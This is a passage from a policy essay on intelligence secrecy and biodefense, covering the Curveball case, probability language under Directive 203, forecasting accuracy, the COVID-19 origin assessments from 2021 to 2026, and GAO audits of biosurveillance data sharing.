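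According to the National Security Archive, Powell held up a vial of powder during the speech to show how little biological agent could kill thousands of people. The foreign intelligence service had allowed the United States to use Curveball's information as long as it hid the source. Listeners therefore could not have known that the claim depended mainly on a man the CIA had never questioned.

Evidence that emerged after the invasion discredited Curveball's story. Two captured trailers that the CIA had called probable germ plants were almost certainly for making hydrogen. Curveball's former supervisors said his office had fired him in 1995, the year he claimed its secret program began. Travel records showed that he was outside Iraq during the supposed fatal accident in 1998. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall, and the agency withdrew his reports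 two months later.

Secrecy was only part of the cause. The CIA's weapons analysts had read many of the warnings and still believed Curveball because his story matched what they expected. The commission mostly blamed those assumptions. It also found that the main problem before the Iraq war was that most analysts thought the same thing, whereas before September 11 it was that agencies held separate pieces of information. More sharing would probably not have changed the CIA weapons analysts' minds, but it might have alerted analysts at other agencies, who had less invested in Curveball, and it would have given Powell a reason to drop the passage.

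### Three reports or one

The commission wanted analysts to be able to distinguish corroboration from repetition. A calculation shows why. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 percent probability, or odds of 1 to 4, that a country has a germ program. Each report is three times as likely to appear if the program exists as if it does not, so it triples the odds.

Three independent reports, each of which triples the odds, raise them from 1:4 to 27:4, a probability of 87 percent. But if all three repeat one source, only the first adds information, and the odds rise only to 3:4, or 43 percent. An analyst who can't see where the reports came from may call the program very likely when the evidence makes it slightly less likely than not.

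An analyst who suspects that three reports of a program share a source cannot simply average the estimates for independent reports and for a single source. Suppose that the program has a prior probability of 20 percent, that independence and a single source are equally likely, and that each report has a 60 percent chance of appearing if the program exists and a 20 percent chance if it does not. Given all three reports, the probability of a program is about 87 percent if they are independent and 43 percent if they share a source. The average is 65 percent, but the correct probability is about 50 percent because the agreement is itself some evidence of a single source. Even if the program exists, three independent sources would all report it only about 22 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for reports from a single source.

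Curveball's reports deserved less weight than the single source in this example. The CIA later suspected that he had invented his story to win permanent asylum. Someone with that motive would tell the same story whether or not the program existed, so his reports should have left the odds at 1 to 4, no matter how many he gave.

*The search for WMD*, a section of the British Iraq Inquiry's report, quotes a February 2004 embassy telegram about a CIA internal review. The review had found several cases in which analysts thought that multiple sources had confirmed information about Iraqi weapons when it all came from one. The CIA had long withheld details about its sources from its own analysts, and its director, George Tenet, ordered an end to the practice. According to The New York Times (2004), the missing details included some sources' links to exile organizations, which would have shown analysts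 possible motives for lying.

The same thing can happen between countries. If several intelligence services unknowingly use the same informant and then exchange reports, their reports seem to confirm one another. The commission thought such exchanges helped explain why Western services agreed so widely about Iraq.

Analysts can avoid counting one informant as several without knowing the informant's name. A code showing that two reports share a source would be enough, along with a note on the source's access and motives. The CIA introduced fuller source descriptions in September 2004. But even a code carries some risk, because anyone who collects all of one informant's reports may be able to work out who had access to everything in them. Officials have to weigh that risk against the danger of counting the same person more than once.

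### Outside review of a secret risk ranking

The government's first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, completed in 2006, was secret mainly because of its content. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) hired Battelle, the contractor that later ran its biodefense center, to rank 28 agents by risk. All were natural pathogens except one, an anthrax strain engineered to resist several drugs. DHS wanted the ranking to guide spending on defenses and asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review it.

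The council's committee recommended against using the DHS bioterrorism risk assessment as the basis for later assessments. Five committee members explained why in Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. They objected mainly to how the assessment treated terrorists. Dozens of experts had estimated the chance that an attacker would choose each pathogen and target, much as engineers estimate the chance of an earthquake. But terrorists, unlike earthquakes, can look for weak targets and choose the attack that suits their aims.

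Estimates of expected deaths can change greatly depending on whether they account for an attacker's deliberate choice. Suppose, hypothetically, that an attacker can choose among ten pathogens, nine of which would kill 100 people and one of which would kill 10,000. If experts give each pathogen a 10 percent chance of being chosen, the expected number of deaths is 1,090. If the attacker knows which one is deadliest and can get it, the number is 10,000. The committee therefore suggested models that work out the attacker's best choice from the attacker's goals. These models also have a weakness, because real attackers may be badly informed or unable to obtain what they want.

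The committee also found the models of disease spread too complex. The models needed values that nobody had measured for any pathogen on the list, even anthrax, so their results looked more precise than they were. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) adds that mathematical and statistical mistakes had "corrupted results". Outside scientists found these ordinary technical faults once the department let them see the work.

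Parnell and colleagues judged the assessment unsuitable for managing risk because its assumptions were not transparent and users could not easily test other scenarios or compare defenses. They did not blame classification for these problems and mentioned it only in a note, where they explained that the document was originally secret and that officials had declassified parts of it for the council's publication. But they also wanted many public and private organizations to take part in later assessments, and even with better software, a secret document excludes anyone without a clearance, such as some hospital planners.

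DHS disputed parts of the review. In a technical reply, it complained that some recommendations concerned matters set by the president and were "far afield" from a review of methods. It attached a May 2008 letter to the president of the National Academies about the advice to discard the assessment, and a summary of a poll of risk and decision analysts. In public, DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations, which left the department to decide which ones qualified. The committee members thought the department's 2008 update had not fixed the problems they had identified.

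DHS asked for this review, but other agencies may not ask for one, so nobody outside the government knows how many other classified assessments contain similar errors.

### The case for protecting sources

Intelligence officers reply to these criticisms, with good reason, that exposing a source can get people killed. In early 2003 CIA officers warned that if Curveball's identity came out, the family he had left in Iraq would be killed. They were right to hide his name, even though he was lying. But Powell could have heard the doubts about him without learning who he was.

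Weak source protection can also reduce what agencies learn. The commission found that foreign services had refused to identify two important sources to the United States because they feared leaks. One was the third person whose single report seemed to support Curveball. If American agencies shared source details more freely with each other, foreign services might share less with all of them. Agencies therefore have some reason to restrict even information that would improve their analysis.

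Officers can also argue that the public hears much more about failures than successes, because disasters lead to inquiries, while an informant whose accurate report prevents one may stay secret for decades. The commission called hindsight an "occupational hazard" and said that attempts to steal secrets about weapons fail more often than they succeed. It accepted that even a spy close to Saddam Hussein might not have learned that Iraq had destroyed its weapons, because only a handful of people knew. Iraq's generals were surprised when Saddam told them in late 2002.

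The argument about unseen successes is reasonable, but it can excuse almost anything if nobody can check it. It also does little to defend the handling of Curveball, because the commission did not rely on hindsight alone. The government had evidence of the hangover, the wall and the warnings about fabrication before Powell spoke. The same agencies also underestimated al-Qa'ida's work on Agent X, so their errors did not all exaggerate the danger. Two cases, Iraq and Afghanistan, are too few to show whether secrecy makes analysts overrate or underrate biological threats.

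## Evidence on intelligence estimates and scientific reporting of biological threats

In 2002, U.S. intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, but they did not explain what "high confidence" meant. The National Intelligence University counts that estimate among several with the same fault. In 2004, Congress passed a law requiring reviewers to check whether analysts properly express their uncertainty, and a 2007 directive applied the requirement across the agencies. Analysts now have stricter rules about wording than most scientists do, but outsiders still can't see most of the evidence for the analysts' judgments.

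A biologist who discovers that a germ has become resistant to a drug publishes the measurements, the method and the statistical uncertainty so that other laboratories can repeat the work. An analyst who reports that a foreign laboratory may be making such a germ gives a judgment, a word for its probability and a level of confidence, but usually withholds much of the basis for them. The analyst's confidence level is an opinion about how good the evidence is, unlike a scientist's 95 percent confidence interval, which is calculated from data with a formula that anyone can check.

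### Kent's odds

Sherman Kent, a historian who ran the CIA office that wrote national estimates, tried to give probability words fixed meanings. His *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) begins with an officer who describes aerial photographs by saying that there is a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, that it is almost certainly military, and that the country could easily turn it into a base for strategic aircraft. The photographs clearly show the airfield and its runway. The second statement is a judgment about something that somebody knows for certain, and the third is about a decision the country's government may not have made yet.

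In 1951 Sherman Kent's office called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor, but a State Department official took the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. He proposed that "probable" mean 75 percent, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" 93 percent, give or take about 6. Some colleagues, whom he called poets, thought numbers made guesses look more precise than they were. The CIA's editors later noted that Kent's effort to quantify judgments "did not prevail".

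Another early CIA study, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, supported Kent's diagnosis. It surveyed what such terms meant to people and found general agreement about "probable" and its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. The Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with printed percentages in 1976. The agencies eventually adopted a compromise in which analysts write words and a directive assigns each a numerical range.

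### The current scale

Intelligence Community Directive 203 applies to analysis by all the US intelligence agencies. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the agencies, issued the current text, *Analytic Standards* (2015), and has since made technical amendments. Under the directive, analysts who express a probability in words must choose from one of two sets of terms.

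| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive discourages mixing the two sets of terms, and analysts who mix them must add a note that the terms mean the same thing. The probability bands differ in width, and "unlikely" and "likely" each cover 25 percentage points. An event that analysts call unlikely may have a 40 percent chance of happening, which many readers would not expect.

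Analysts report confidence separately from probability because confidence indicates how far new evidence is likely to move the estimate. Suppose two people are estimating the share of red marbles in separate large barrels. One has drawn ten marbles and the other a thousand, and 70 percent of each sample was red. Both estimate 70 percent, but the second has good reason to be more confident. If each draws ten more and only two are red, the first person's estimate falls to 45 percent, while the second's stays just above 69. Analysts can also be highly confident in a probability of one half, as with a fair coin.

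The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers may confuse the two. "We have low confidence that an attack is likely" sounds like a forecast that no attack will happen, but the analysts mean that an attack is more likely than not and their evidence is thin. The directive provides seven numerical ranges for probability but doesn't define low, moderate or high confidence. Agencies usually say low confidence means that the information is scant, questionable or fragmentary.

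Other provisions resemble scientific norms. Analysts should describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternative explanations and say what new information would change their minds. Reviewers find it hard to tell whether analysts have met these standards. *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, a journal editorial, summarizes an experiment by Marcoci and colleagues in which individual raters applied the standards unreliably, and dependable ratings required at least three raters working together. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that respected insiders established the profession's methods without testing them, and that some of these methods may make analysis worse.

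A practitioner writing for The Cipher Brief, a national security website, calls the likelihood scale restrictive and thinks analysts seldom use it. The writer says analysts do much of their best work by email or telephone, and that policymakers rarely need to know whether an event is likely or very likely.

### How readers understand the words

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested whether readers understand the official probability terms as intended. They recruited 924 members of the public, just over half in Australia and only 3 percent in the United States. Each participant read eight sentences from published US intelligence reports, including a prediction that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" keep deteriorating, and gave lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers had in mind.

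The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups of 225 to 236 people. One group saw only the words, one could click a link to the official table, one could hover over the term to see its range, and one saw the range in brackets after the term. The main measure was how much a participant's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if someone took "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 percent and the official range was 5 to 20 percent, the two ranges shared 10 of the 19 points they covered together, an overlap of about 53 percent.

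Average agreement with the official meanings was 32 percent among readers who saw only words and 66 percent among those who saw numbers in brackets. The link and the hover text helped much less. This fits Budescu and colleagues' earlier study of climate reports, in which readers opened the table of meanings only about one time in eight. So publishing a scale does little good if the numbers are not in the sentence. Even when they were, readers did not fully adopt the official meanings.

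The order of the words and the number may also matter. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment in which "unlikely [20% chance]" made people more inclined to name outcomes at or beyond the very end of the range, while "20% chance [unlikely]" produced answers spread fairly evenly above and below the correct one.

*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review that drew on 24 studies of how people interpret probability terms, put the average for "very likely" at 84 percent. That is within the official intelligence range, but individual answers varied widely. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, one reader may take "likely" to mean at least 50 percent and another at least 75. Two officials can therefore leave the same briefing with different ideas of the risk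 and not realize it.

Most of these participants were not intelligence professionals. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, did study small groups of Canadian and British analysts, and used their answers to propose ranges closer to how analysts already use the words. Those ranges would help analysts be consistent with each other, but would not help a health official who had never seen the scale.

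### How accurate the forecasts are

Researchers can score a forecast even when its basis is secret, because they need only the stated probability and the outcome. David Mandel and Alan Barnes did this in 2014 with 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports. The analysts were good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, and senior analysts did better than junior ones. Their main fault was expressing more doubt than their record justified. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, a paper on technology predictions, reports that the intelligence forecasts explained 76 percent of the variance in outcomes. It attributes this result, which was much better than earlier research had found, to greater accountability. The forecasts came from one country's analysts, who mostly wrote about politics and conflict.

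Secret information may contribute less to accuracy than people assume. Between 2011 and 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community paid five university groups to compete at forecasting hundreds of world events. The organizers used the Brier score, which *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* defines as the sum of squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score sharply. An 80 percent forecast scores 0.08 (0.2² + 0.2²) if the event happens and 1.28 (0.8² + 0.8²) if it does not.

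The Good Judgment Project collected forecasts from volunteers around the world. Seth Goldstein and colleagues compared its results with those of cleared analysts, who had bet on the same kinds of question in an internal prediction market. The volunteers' combined forecasts were more accurate, although the volunteers had no access to classified files. But the two groups also differed in size, motivation and how the organizers combined individual forecasts. A better method of combining forecasts could have produced the volunteers' lead even if the classified files were useful.

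None of these studies tested forecasts of biological threats in particular. The nearest open test is *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, in which a crowd's stated probabilities about outbreaks closely matched how often the events occurred. Natural outbreaks are frequent enough to score such forecasts, but major biological attacks are too rare. If one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a major attack at 2 percent and another puts it at 4 percent, they would expect half an attack and one attack over 25 years, a difference too small for any scoring rule to show who was more accurate. Judgments about past events are even harder to score because the answer may never emerge.

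### COVID-19 origins in 2021

U.S. intelligence agencies have published unusually extensive work on the origin of the COVID-19 pandemic. In May 2021 they began a 90-day review for President Biden. That August, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published the review's main conclusions in the two-page *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*.

The agencies agreed that SARS-CoV-2 had first infected people no later than November 2019, and judged that nobody had developed it as a weapon. They thought Chinese officials had not known about it before the outbreak began. Most agencies assessed with low confidence that it was probably not genetically engineered, while two thought there was not enough evidence to say.

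US intelligence agencies disagreed about how the first person caught SARS-CoV-2. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts at ODNI, favored exposure to an infected animal with low confidence. They gave weight to Chinese officials' lack of foreknowledge of the virus and to the many ways an animal virus could have reached people. One agency favored a laboratory incident with moderate confidence, giving weight to the inherent risk of coronavirus research. Three others could not choose between the two explanations, and all the agencies considered both plausible.

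ODNI did not name the agencies at the time, but later disclosures identify several of them. The table combines the 2021 summary with the later documents.

| Agency | August 2021 | June 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Laboratory, moderate confidence | Laboratory | No new judgment published |
| Department of Energy | Undecided | Laboratory | No new judgment published |
| CIA | Undecided | Undecided | Laboratory, low confidence |
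| National Intelligence Council and four unnamed agencies | Animal, low confidence | Animal | No new judgment published |
| One unnamed agency | Undecided | Undecided | No new judgment published |

The agencies saw much of the same intelligence and the same scientific papers, so their views were not independent and readers cannot treat the five-to-three split as a vote. Similarly, Curveball's story did not become better supported when several services repeated it. ODNI attributed the split largely to differences in how agencies weighed the intelligence and the scientific papers, and outsiders could read only the papers.

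The 2021 public summary also broke the directive's rule on wording, which is meant to prevent confusion. The sentence on genetic engineering combined "low confidence" with "probably", and the sentences on origin combined confidence levels with "most likely".

The summary did state what would change the analysts' minds: information about the earliest patients, evidence of the path from an animal, or proof that a Wuhan laboratory had been handling the virus or a very close relative before the outbreak. A fuller, 17-page version followed in October. It contained a section making the case for a laboratory incident, according to the Washington Examiner's *Intelligence community releases spy agency's 'case' for Wuhan lab leak COVID-19 hypothesis*. This gave readers more of the reasoning, but they still could not examine the intelligence.

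### The 2023 law and its report

In 2023 Congress unanimously passed the COVID-19 Origin Act, which required ODNI to declassify information on possible links between the pandemic and the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In June ODNI (2023) published a report with about four pages of findings and three of definitions. It put the rest in a classified annex to protect sources and methods, and said the annex was consistent with the public text.

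The report named the FBI and the Department of Energy as the agencies that favored a laboratory incident, "although for different reasons". It did not give those reasons or the confidence level of any agency's view. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the two agencies' reasons strengthened each other's case or whether each agency thought the other's argument was bad.

Some of the report's findings allow a direct comparison of intelligence and scientific reporting. ODNI wrote that the closest virus the institute was known to have collected, RaTG13, was 96.2 percent similar to SARS-CoV-2, and that a direct ancestor would have to be more than 99 percent similar. Scientists had published both genomes, so anyone with the right software could compare them. In a genome of about 30,000 letters, a 96.2 percent match leaves more than 1,100 differences, and a 99 percent match leaves about 300.

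ODNI also wrote that several of the institute's researchers had been ill in the autumn of 2019, that it had no indication any of them had been hospitalized with COVID-like symptoms, and that the illnesses supported neither explanation. The report did not include how many people fell ill, when, or with which symptoms. A scientist would ask for these details, and without them readers could not judge whether the analysts had interpreted the illnesses correctly.

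The analysts reported no indication that the institute had held SARS-CoV-2 or a close relative before the pandemic, and no direct evidence of a specific accident, though they thought some researchers had probably used inadequate safety precautions. The lack of any indication is strong evidence that the institute did not hold such a virus if American intelligence would almost certainly have detected one, but very weak evidence if it had only a 10 percent chance of doing so. Agencies have to keep that chance secret because disclosing it would reveal to China how well their spying works.

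### The CIA's judgment of January 2025

On January 25, 2025, two days after John Ratcliffe became director, the CIA announced that it now judged, with low confidence, that COVID-19 was more likely to have a research-related origin than a natural one. It still considered both plausible. CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak* reported that the judgment was not based on new intelligence, and that the CIA had completed it under Biden's director, William Burns, before Ratcliffe ordered its release.

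The CIA's announcement gave a conclusion and almost no reasoning. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the agency had learned anything new, and KSL's *CIA now says COVID-19 'more likely' to have come from lab* called this unclear. An agency can properly change its mind without new facts, for example by finding an error in its earlier analysis. If the CIA found such an error, it did not tell the public what it was.

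Journalists varied in how well they conveyed the CIA's uncertainty about the origin of Covid-19. Lillis explained for CNN, in *CIA assesses lab leak most plausible source of Covid-19*, that the agency had low confidence in its judgment and that a natural origin remained possible. The Daily Mail reported in its headline that the CIA had concluded that the virus came from a laboratory. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organization, objected that the agency had said only that a laboratory origin was more likely than a natural one.

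A spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry replied by citing an earlier joint study between China and the World Health Organization, whose experts had concluded that a laboratory leak was "extremely unlikely" (The Washington Times, 2025). Those experts used a different probability scale from the American one, so readers had no common scale for comparing the two official verdicts, despite their similar wording.

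Robert Garry of Tulane University, who helped write an influential 2020 paper against the idea that SARS-CoV-2 was engineered, had argued for a natural origin before the CIA changed its position. *Written Testimony of Robert F. Garry, PhD* (Garry, 2024) addressed a Senate hearing on the "available evidence". Virologists can dispute each other's readings of a genome or a map of early cases, but the CIA's low-confidence judgment gave Garry and his opponents no data to dispute. It was therefore unlikely to change the mind of anyone who wanted to see the evidence first.

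Some security specialists argued instead that the agencies were too hesitant. *The U.S. Intelligence Community and the Roots of the Pandemic Virus*, a review of the 2021 positions, argued that plentiful open information strengthened the laboratory judgment and the moderate confidence attached to it. Because the directive does not define the confidence levels, nobody can demonstrate that the right level was moderate rather than low.

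### What emerged in 2026

The most detailed inside account comes from James Erdman, a CIA operations officer who spent a year on an ODNI task force that examined the files. *Written Testimony of James E. Erdman III* (2026), given to a Senate committee in May, alleges that CIA managers repeatedly overrode analysts who favored a laboratory incident. By his account, eight of the ten people reviewing the question in late 2022 supported that explanation with low confidence. Managers sent the draft back after a new report arrived, and in March 2023 they changed the conclusion to "we may never precisely know". He said the eventual change in November 2024 did not follow significant new information either, but came after leaders told the analysts to choose.

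Erdman also claimed that the National Intelligence Council settled its own position by a vote of five to one, and that there was no other record of why. If so, even someone with clearance to read the file could not have reconstructed the reasoning.

Erdman testified under oath but relied partly on unnamed whistleblowers and clearly believed the laboratory explanation. A CIA spokesperson called the testimony "dishonest political theater", according to *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe* by U.S. Right to Know, a group that has sued for records on the pandemic's origins. The group also reported that Erdman had acknowledged finding no explicit evidence of a coordinated cover-up. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing the drafts.

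On June 18, 2026, ODNI released nearly 400 pages, comprising 67 items, mostly emails (ODNI, *Document Index*, 2026). The release came two days after a deadline in a new declassification law, though ODNI did not cite that law. The most substantial item was a heavily redacted May 2020 assessment by the Energy Department's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Its analysts found that the Wuhan institute had everything necessary for an accidental release of a modified virus, including a suitable related virus and the means to alter it. They did not claim that such a release had happened, and the finding establishes only that it was possible.

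The analysts placed "equal weight" on a leak of a modified virus, a leak of a natural virus and natural emergence. If these weights were probabilities, each explanation would get one third, and a laboratory leak of either kind would get two thirds, which is "likely" on the official scale. But the analysts may only have meant that all three deserved attention. Kent had complained about the same kind of ambiguity in "a serious possibility" almost seventy years earlier.

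The emails show analysts arguing much as scientists do. In March 2020 one urged colleagues to set "a very high threshold" before concluding that researchers had enhanced the virus, but insisted that they rigorously investigate a laboratory origin. *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, the press statement ODNI issued with the files, was far less careful. It treated a laboratory origin as established and accused Anthony Fauci, the former head of the government's infectious disease institute, of manipulating the assessments. U.S. Right to Know found that the documents gave a more limited picture. In one exchange, officials considered asking Fauci to review the 2021 assessment but decided against it because of his apparent conflict of interest.

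ODNI published the files along with its accusation, so readers could compare the two. They could not do this with the CIA's January 2025 statement. But officials chose which pages to release, so the selection could mislead even if every page is accurate.

In November, Kamb (2026) reported in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* that a retired CIA officer who had helped review the intelligence disputed ODNI's claim that it could release no more of the COVID origins records. The officer said that reports remained readable after redaction. If that is right, the agencies could protect their informants and still publish much of what the informants said. ODNI's position would be reasonable if the remaining text pointed to a particular person, but only someone who has seen the reports can judge whether it does.

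### Judging before the data are in

The strongest argument for estimates is that officials often have to act before anyone can publish replicable data. Suppose analysts see a 20 percent chance, with low confidence, that someone has released anthrax in a subway. Early antibiotics would save 1,000 lives if the attack is real, while the side effects of treating everyone would do as much harm as 10 deaths. Treatment is then worthwhile at any probability above 1 percent. Even if the analysts have overstated the probability fourfold, it is still 5 percent, and waiting for a laboratory to confirm the release would be a mistake.

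Directive 203 requires analysts to deliver their work in time for someone to act on it, and not to avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong. Erdman accused the COVID-19 analysts of avoiding such a judgment by continuing to pursue scientific questions when they should have reached a conclusion. He has a point that analysis is meant to inform decisions, but "roughly even odds" is also a judgment, and an analyst who honestly holds it does not become more useful by picking a side. No urgent decision in 2024 depended on the answer either, since both explanations were plausible enough to justify safer laboratories and closer monitoring of animal markets.

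Intelligence analysts can also use evidence that no journal could print, such as an informant's account or an intercepted message. A scientist limited to published data on a secret program would have almost nothing to analyze. Officials restricted to replicable findings would have had to ignore the Soviet Union's large secret weapons program.

Open publication lets outsiders find mistakes, including people no agency would have thought to consult. Erdman told the senators that scientists without clearances and amateurs on the internet had worked out the pandemic's origin faster than the agencies. Because the laboratory explanation is not known to be true, the example mostly shows that people without clearances could join the argument and produce ideas that others could test. It would be strong evidence for openness if that explanation were confirmed.

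Publication also lets the public prepare. The Federation of American Scientists' *COVID-19 Highlights Need for Public Intelligence* (2020) noted that the director of national intelligence had discussed the danger of a pandemic at an open hearing in 2019. The annual hearing did not take place in 2020, reportedly to avoid testimony that conflicted with White House statements, and the written threat assessment stayed classified. Agencies had little to offer the public beyond reminders about hand washing. A general pandemic warning would not have exposed any informant, and hospitals could have used it without knowing how analysts reached it.

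## Audits of information sharing among biodefense agencies

The analysts who disagreed about COVID-19's origin had seen much of the same evidence, but agencies that watch for new outbreaks often do not see each other's data, because each collects its own and reports to its own leaders. Specialists call this stovepiping because information moves up within one agency without crossing to others that could use it. When auditors asked agencies why they did not share health data, the agencies mostly gave reasons other than classification, which critics of secrecy tend to blame.

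### Four obstacles

Officials can share a classified report only with people who have both a clearance and a need-to-know. They can share it more widely by declassifying it or by writing a version that omits the classified information.

Privacy and public health laws restrict information sharing separately from classification rules. Hospitals and states collect most disease reports, and they often pass them to the federal government on condition that it limit who else sees them. A security clearance does not give anyone the right to read a patient's chart, even a CIA officer with access to every compartment.

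Some agencies are willing and legally free to share information, but their computers can't exchange the data, or the records are on paper. Others are able to share but prefer not to, because they distrust the recipient or want to keep control of their subject. The desire for control is the hardest of these obstacles to detect, because officials who withhold information for that reason can usually cite a law as their justification.

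### The biosurveillance center

In 2007 Congress created the National Biosurveillance Integration Center in the Department of Homeland Security to combine data on people, animals, plants, food and the environment and spot dangerous outbreaks early. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined the center repeatedly. GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2009) found that the center lacked data and staff from its partner agencies, some of which did not trust it with their information.

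For *Biosurveillance* (2015), GAO interviewed and surveyed 19 departments and agencies. Only five gave the National Biosurveillance Integration Center raw data, and three had lent it a dedicated liaison. The table shows what the others withheld and what had changed by the time of GAO's *Biodefense* (2023).

| Agency | Data withheld in 2015 | Reason given | Position in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | Some reports from state, local and tribal sources | Agreements with those sources, privacy law | Still unable to share |
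| Veterans Affairs | Some patient data | Health privacy law | Shares combined data without names |
| Food and Drug Administration | Some food and drug contamination data | Company secrets | No new arrangement reported |
| Unnamed disease-monitoring agency | Some of its data | Possible harm to farm trade or public confidence | Not reported |
| Unnamed disease-monitoring agency | Some health information | Homeland Security's police and security roles | Not reported |

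Classification is not among these reasons, partly because GAO did not ask the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The center did not yet have a direct relationship with ODNI and dealt with the intelligence agencies through Homeland Security's intelligence office.

The Veterans Affairs case shows that agencies can overcome a legal obstacle to sharing data when both sides want to. The department and the center agreed on a partnership in 2015, and since June 2017 the center's approved analysts have been able to use medical data with patients' identities removed. CDC officials told GAO that doing the same would be impractical because they would have to renegotiate with each state. They could share combined figures, but removing identifying details from some data took so long that the data were no longer useful.

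The CDC depends on states to report data, and a state that sets conditions on sharing its data is in much the same position as the foreign intelligence service that controlled access to Curveball. If the CDC broke its promises to states, they might report less, leaving it with less to share. The CDC therefore has reason to withhold some data, which an outsider might mistake for guarding its territory.

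Incompatible systems are a more ordinary problem. The Agriculture and Interior departments could not merge their wildlife disease data, partly because their databases were incompatible and partly because some of the data were commercially sensitive. Water utilities report violations of drinking-water standards to the Environmental Protection Agency every quarter, which is far too slow to catch an attack. The Department of Health and Human Services had made minimal progress on a national disease-monitoring network that Congress first required in 2006. During the pandemic, one state found that its own system could handle only about 100 users at once, according to Route Fifty's *Biosurveillance network crucial to public health preparedness, GAO says* (2022). In November 2023, GAO reported that the departments had not acted on any of its 12 recommendations about the national network or its four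 about wildlife data.

The 2015 audit also contains evidence against the simplest version of the stovepiping complaint, since agencies were sharing a good deal of information but bypassing the center. Eight of the 11 agencies with major disease-monitoring duties said the center's products helped them identify outbreaks little or not at all, generally because they got the same information sooner from each other. Ten of the 11 already combined information from outside their own field. Agencies with smaller roles and fewer contacts liked the products better. The center was meant to find new patterns by comparing every agency's raw data, but no agency received any such findings.

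In 2023, 11 of 12 agencies said they used the center's products. GAO had chosen some of the 12 because they knew those products, so the figure does not prove that the center had improved. The center had six federal employees, about 30 contractors and a budget of roughly $16 million. A reorganization in December 2017 had removed both federal employees from its outreach team. Its advisory board and interagency working group, which were meant to connect the agencies, lapsed until 2021 and so were inactive when COVID-19 arrived, for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

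In 2015, GAO gave Congress options rather than recommendations, ranging from giving the center more power to obtain data to repealing the law that created it. In 2023, GAO made one recommendation, that the center set clearer performance measures and deadlines. GAO closed the recommendation after the Department of Homeland Security supplied new plans in February 2025, but this did not get the center any CDC records.

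### National strategy and the Bipartisan Commission

In 2017, GAO found that the government had no way to use threat information to set biodefense spending priorities across all the agencies involved, according to HSToday. The first national biodefense strategy followed in 2018. By March 2023, agencies had not carried out 21 of 29 recommendations on preparing for biological incidents, according to GAO's *Actions Needed to Address Long Standing Challenges*.

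The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private panel led by former senior officials, has pressed for many of the same changes. It can hold meetings and question willing witnesses, but it can't demand files. Its director told Congress that its 2015 report made 33 recommendations with 87 action items (George, 2023, *Statement for the Record*). In its *National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024), the commission made 36 recommendations and counted 15 departments, nine independent agencies and the Smithsonian Institution with biodefense duties, and 32 congressional committees with some authority over them.

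The government carried out part of the 2015 program. Officials wrote the national strategy, and Congress required an annual account of biodefense spending. The first account, in January 2023, reported about $12 billion for fiscal year 2022 but did not break the total down by agency or match it to the duties in the strategy, so nobody could use it to check whether the problem GAO described in 2017 remained.

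The commission recommended a single manager for intelligence on biological threats. In 2019 the director of national intelligence gave the job to the head of an existing counterproliferation center, but later directors did not give the center enough resources. Congress then added "Biosecurity" to the center's name and expanded its authority. In 2024 the commission wrote that this had "yet to produce desired results."

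The commission also complained that the intelligence agencies had never published a comprehensive unclassified analysis of the biological threat, and that their 2023 public threat assessment contained only four sentences on it. It blamed this partly on poor coordination. The State Department publishes considerably more on the same subject in its arms-control compliance reports, so secrecy alone doesn't explain the omission. The commission is less persuasive when it cites the split over COVID-19's origin as evidence of "disjointed analysis", because agencies that share all their information can still disagree.

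Other recommendations remained open in 2024. The commission still wanted to replace BioWatch, a network of urban air samplers that it called "a waste of money". It wanted agencies to sign data-sharing agreements before an emergency, which would directly address the CDC's problem. It also wanted a standing system for determining who was responsible for an attack, which George had told Congress the country had no plan for.

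*Deterrence by Resilience*, an August 2026 report from Harvard's Belfer Center by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, raises concerns about the same gap. It treats the pandemic as a stress test that the country's monitoring systems failed, and attribution as a means of deterrence, since an attacker who expects to be identified has a reason to hold back. But a laboratory may be able to match a strain while only an intelligence agency knows who bought it, so attribution depends on sharing information between people who work under different secrecy rules.

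### What the auditors could not see

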